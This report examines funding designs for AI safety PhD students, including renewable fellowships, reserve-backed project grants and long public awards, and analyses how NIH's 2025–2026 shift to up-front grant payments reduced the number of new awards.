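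The closest AI safety example is the Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowship, which the foundation renews each year. It pays up to $40,000 a year in living costs and covers tuition if the student needs it. The foundation promised renewal for the duration of the PhD in its call for the first cohort, but set a maximum of three years in its answers to applicants.

For renewal, the student's research only has to stay focused on cooperative AI, which covers problems that arise when AI systems interact with each other or with people. It doesn't have to match the original proposal. A student who publishes nothing in the first year because an ambitious idea failed could still expect another year of funding. This is close to the lenient early review in Manso's model, although yearly renewal gives the student at most a year of certainty.

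The foundation also tops up existing support. If a university already pays a stipend of $25,000, the foundation adds $15,000 and leaves the university or supervisor to pay the tuition they would normally cover. A student who lost the top-up would live on less but keep their place in the program. Top-ups let the foundation support more students for the same money, while the university still pays for most of the degree.

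The Cooperative AI Foundation chose its first cohort of PhD fellows from 177 applications, according to *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. The fellowship is a smaller commitment than FLI's five years, but the foundation has since chosen a second cohort (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*).

### A project grant with money in reserve

A funder could keep its two-year project grants and separately promise to support any newly hired student until they finish the degree. The project would still end on time. The funder would keep a reserve to pay for the student in years three to five, and would draw on it only if the supervisor couldn't find other money.

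For one student on a $180,000 grant, the reserve would have to hold $270,000. With ten students at different universities, the funder would seldom need the full amount for every student. If each supervisor makes two later applications to other funders, each with a 60% chance of success, the reserve would pay out $1.296 million on average. The ten grants and these payouts would cost the funder about $3.1 million, compared with $4.5 million for ten five-year awards.

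The funder would still have to reserve more than the average, and as much as $2.7 million to protect against a shock that made other funding scarce for all ten supervisors at once.

Supervisors with a guarantee would have less reason to look for other money. The funder could require them to apply elsewhere before it released the money, and limit each grant to one guaranteed student. It could also pay only the direct costs of finishing. At UNC Chapel Hill's rate of $66,000 a year, three years would cost about $200,000 instead of $270,000.

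No AI safety funder is known to have reserved money in this way. Open Philanthropy took a weaker approach in a 2021 call that offered up to $1 million over up to two years. Grantees might later be invited to apply for larger and longer grants, according to the Alignment Newsletter Podcast. An invitation to apply gives a good group some hope of further funding, but it doesn't guarantee a department the money to pay a stipend.

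### Long public awards

AI safety researchers can also apply for general awards that last longer than most project grants in their field. The US National Science Foundation's CAREER grant supports untenured assistant professors for five years. It is worth at least $400,000, including indirect costs, and the minimum is higher in some fields.

A CAREER grant at the $400,000 minimum pays for one student for about four years and three months at the full Texas rate of $94,000 a year, with nothing left for travel or the professor's summer salary, so even this grant may not cover a whole PhD. But it gives the professor several years to look for the rest of the money, and NSF doesn't require a new competition halfway through. However, NSF pays some multi-year grants in instalments, and the later ones depend on progress and on NSF having the money.

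UK Research and Innovation's Future Leaders Fellowships can last up to seven years, usually with four years of funding first and a further three after a review. Unusually, the host university has to commit to a permanent post for the fellow and agree in advance to pay the salary after UKRI's funding ends, so the temporary grant helps to create a long career.

The fellowship generally doesn't pay for PhD studentships, so a fellow who wants students may need the university to fund them. A UK group could combine the fellow's salary with a studentship from another source, so that neither the fellow nor the student would depend on a short AI safety grant.

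These schemes cover a wide range of science, which is the main difficulty for a safety researcher. Applicants have to persuade reviewers who may know little about the risks of advanced AI, and the funder can't guarantee that any of its awards will go to AI safety.

| Design | What the funder promises | When it may stop | Who carries the remaining risk | AI safety example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student fellowship | Up to five years of stipend and tuition | After the stated years | Supervisor or department | FLI and Open Philanthropy |
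| Fellowship with yearly renewal | One year at a time, for at most three years | Any year, if the topic changes | Student and department | Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Centre grant | Five years for a whole group | When the grant period ends | University, especially for late arrivals | Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI |
| Start-up package | A fixed sum for a new group | When the package is spent | University for the salary, professor for later grants | Long-Term Future Fund's grant to Krueger's group |
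| Endowed chair or new faculty line | A permanent endowment, or a salary for some years | Never with an endowment, otherwise when the gift ends | University | Unclear |
| Rolling renewal | A decision more than a year ahead | At a review, with notice | Student and department, for the years not yet promised | None known |
| Project grant with a reserve | A short project and enough to finish each student | After the project, except for students | Funder | None known |
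| CAREER grant | Five years | After five years, or earlier if instalments stop | University and professor | Open to safety researchers |
| Future Leaders Fellowship | Four years, then possibly three more | At the review | University | Open to safety researchers |

### What it costs to promise later years

Money promised to current students can't also fund next year's applicants. How much this reduces new awards depends on whether the funder pays annually or pays the full amount upfront.

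The funder in the earlier example spends $4.5 million a year on 50 students and takes on ten new ones each year. If it switches to paying for each new PhD in full on the first day, it must still make the yearly payments it promised to the 40 students who have already started.

| Year after the change | Students on old yearly payments | Money left for new students | New PhDs paid in full |
|---|---|---|---|
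| 1 | 40 | $0.9M | 2 |
| 2 | 30 | $1.8M | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | $2.7M | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | $3.6M | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | $4.5M | 10 |

From year five onward the funder supports as many new students as before, but by then it has supported 20 fewer than it otherwise would have. It could avoid this shortfall with a one-off $9 million, equal to the amount it had already promised existing students for later years. Almost all the harm from paying up front therefore falls on people who apply in the first few years.

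NIH began a partial change of this kind in summer 2025, when the Trump administration required it to pay for many new grants in a lump sum instead of year by year.

ACT for NIH (2026), an advocacy group, illustrates the effect with four-year grants. With $2 million, NIH can pay for the first year of four grants that average $500,000 a year. If it pays for all four years of one grant upfront, it uses the whole $2 million and the other three have to wait.

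Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of NIH's institutes, estimated that putting half the money into up-front payments would cut the number of grants from about 10,000 to 6,200, according to R&D World's *What the NIH's new funding model means for your lab*. If grants last four years, half the money would still start 5,000 grants, but the other half would start only 1,250 instead of 5,000, because all four years of each grant would be paid for at once.

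### Whether the policy reduced the number of NIH awards

NIH made 12,588 grants in 2025, compared with an average of 16,099 over the previous decade, ITIF reports. The number of researchers who won R01s fell 24%, from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*.

The best evidence that up-front payment played a large part in the drop in awards is that NIH spent its full budget. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) found that the agency had committed all its money by the end of both fiscal years, 2025 and 2026, yet the number of awards fell in each. Each award therefore took a larger share of the year's budget on average. Larger grants could also have this effect, but paying multi-year grants up front has it automatically.

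The timing is also consistent with up-front payment reducing the number of new awards. AAMC found that NIH rarely paid competitive research grants up front until the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, when the practice grew quickly. AONL reports that NIH leaders acknowledged the policy had probably contributed to fewer awards for early-career researchers. New neuroscience grants were 37% below the average of the previous nine years, and The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025* attributes most of that decline to lump-sum payments.

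Applicants to the National Cancer Institute saw the effect quickly. Don Moynihan, a public policy scholar who published an anonymous insider's account of the change, reported in *Alert* (2025) that the institute's funding cutoff had fallen from nearly the top 10% of applications to the top 4%.

Success rates are a less reliable guide than award numbers because they fall when applications rise, even if NIH makes as many awards as before. The R01 success rate fell from 27% to 20% for established investigators and from 26% to 19% for those within ten years of their degree. Part of the fall for the younger group came from a rise in applications.

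Several other things slowed NIH down at the same time. It ran about 44 days behind its usual spending pace in fiscal year 2025 and 42 days behind through early July 2026, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). A former NIH official described an extra review in which other parts of the administration could stop awards she had already signed. A government shutdown in October and November 2025 caused further delay.

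In Fierce Biotech's *Despite boosted funding, NIH still slow to award grants* (2026), Berg also blames the delays on screening grants for fit with the agency's new priorities, possible White House budget office limits on funds, and the loss of senior staff. The government blamed the shutdown and claimed that NIH was only about 2% behind its normal pace.

The figures during fiscal year 2026 help to separate delay from a lasting fall:

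| Competitive awards from 1 October to | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 2,546 | 2,322 | 1,189 |
| 30 June | 7,959 | Below 6,224 | 6,224 |

In early March 2026, the number of NIH awards was about half of the previous year's, according to Berg. By the end of June it had passed the previous year's, according to AAMC's *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026 (Oct. 1-June 30)* (2026), so much of the spring shortfall was due to delay. But it was still 22% below 2024, and the number of R01s was 18% below.

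By 15 May 2026, NIH had fully funded 601 competitive awards up front, for a total of $402 million, according to AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026). That is about $670,000 each, so many were probably small or short. Paying yearly instead would have left enough money to start about 600 more awards of the same size if the awards lasted two years on average, or about 1,200 if they lasted three. At the end of June, NIH was 1,735 awards behind 2024. The dates don't match exactly, and NIH also funded some awards up front in earlier years, but the policy could plausibly account for a third to two-thirds of that gap.

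Delays can also encourage up-front payment, because an agency that reaches July with too much unspent money can spend it faster by paying several years of a grant at once. Moynihan's source thought the policy might have begun as an honest attempt by NIH staff to spend the budget in time. The delays could therefore have reduced the number of awards indirectly, even though NIH caught up on its spending.

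AAMC's report of a second fall in 2026 needs some care for the same reason. If its total includes yearly payments to continuing projects, a grant that NIH paid in full in 2025 would drop out of the 2026 count even though the research continued. The fall in new competitive awards is better evidence of fewer opportunities for applicants.

Cancelled and withheld grants are a separate problem that up-front payment didn't cause. ITIF counts more than 2,200 cancellations, worth $3.8 billion, and another $1.7 billion that the government withheld. Those decisions took money from projects NIH had already approved and badly damaged the labs concerned.

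*Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026), an opinion article in The Scientist, predicts that the delays from NIH's new method of choosing grants will be short-lived and that the effect of up-front payment will last longer. A Senate spending bill for 2026 would have limited up-front awards to their 2024 number, according to ACT for NIH (2025). As of June, NIH was still making far more of them than in earlier years. In October 2026, NIH (2026) announced a record number of grants to early-career investigators, which suggests that these investigators may have done better in 2026 than in 2025.

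The change gives some protection to the labs that do win money, because a shutdown or a late annual payment can't interrupt a grant that NIH has already paid in full. It doesn't give them longer grants, though, since NIH was already awarding research grants for four or five years.

An AI safety philanthropy has more freedom than NIH because it doesn't have to spend its budget by the end of September. It can promise a student five years of funding, pay one year at a time, and keep the rest in a dedicated account. This leaves no more money for new applicants than if the university held the funds, but if the student leaves early or wins another fellowship, the funder can give the remainder to somebody else without asking for it back. If the funder fails, as the FTX Future Fund did, the student could still lose the remaining funding unless the account is legally protected from the funder's creditors.
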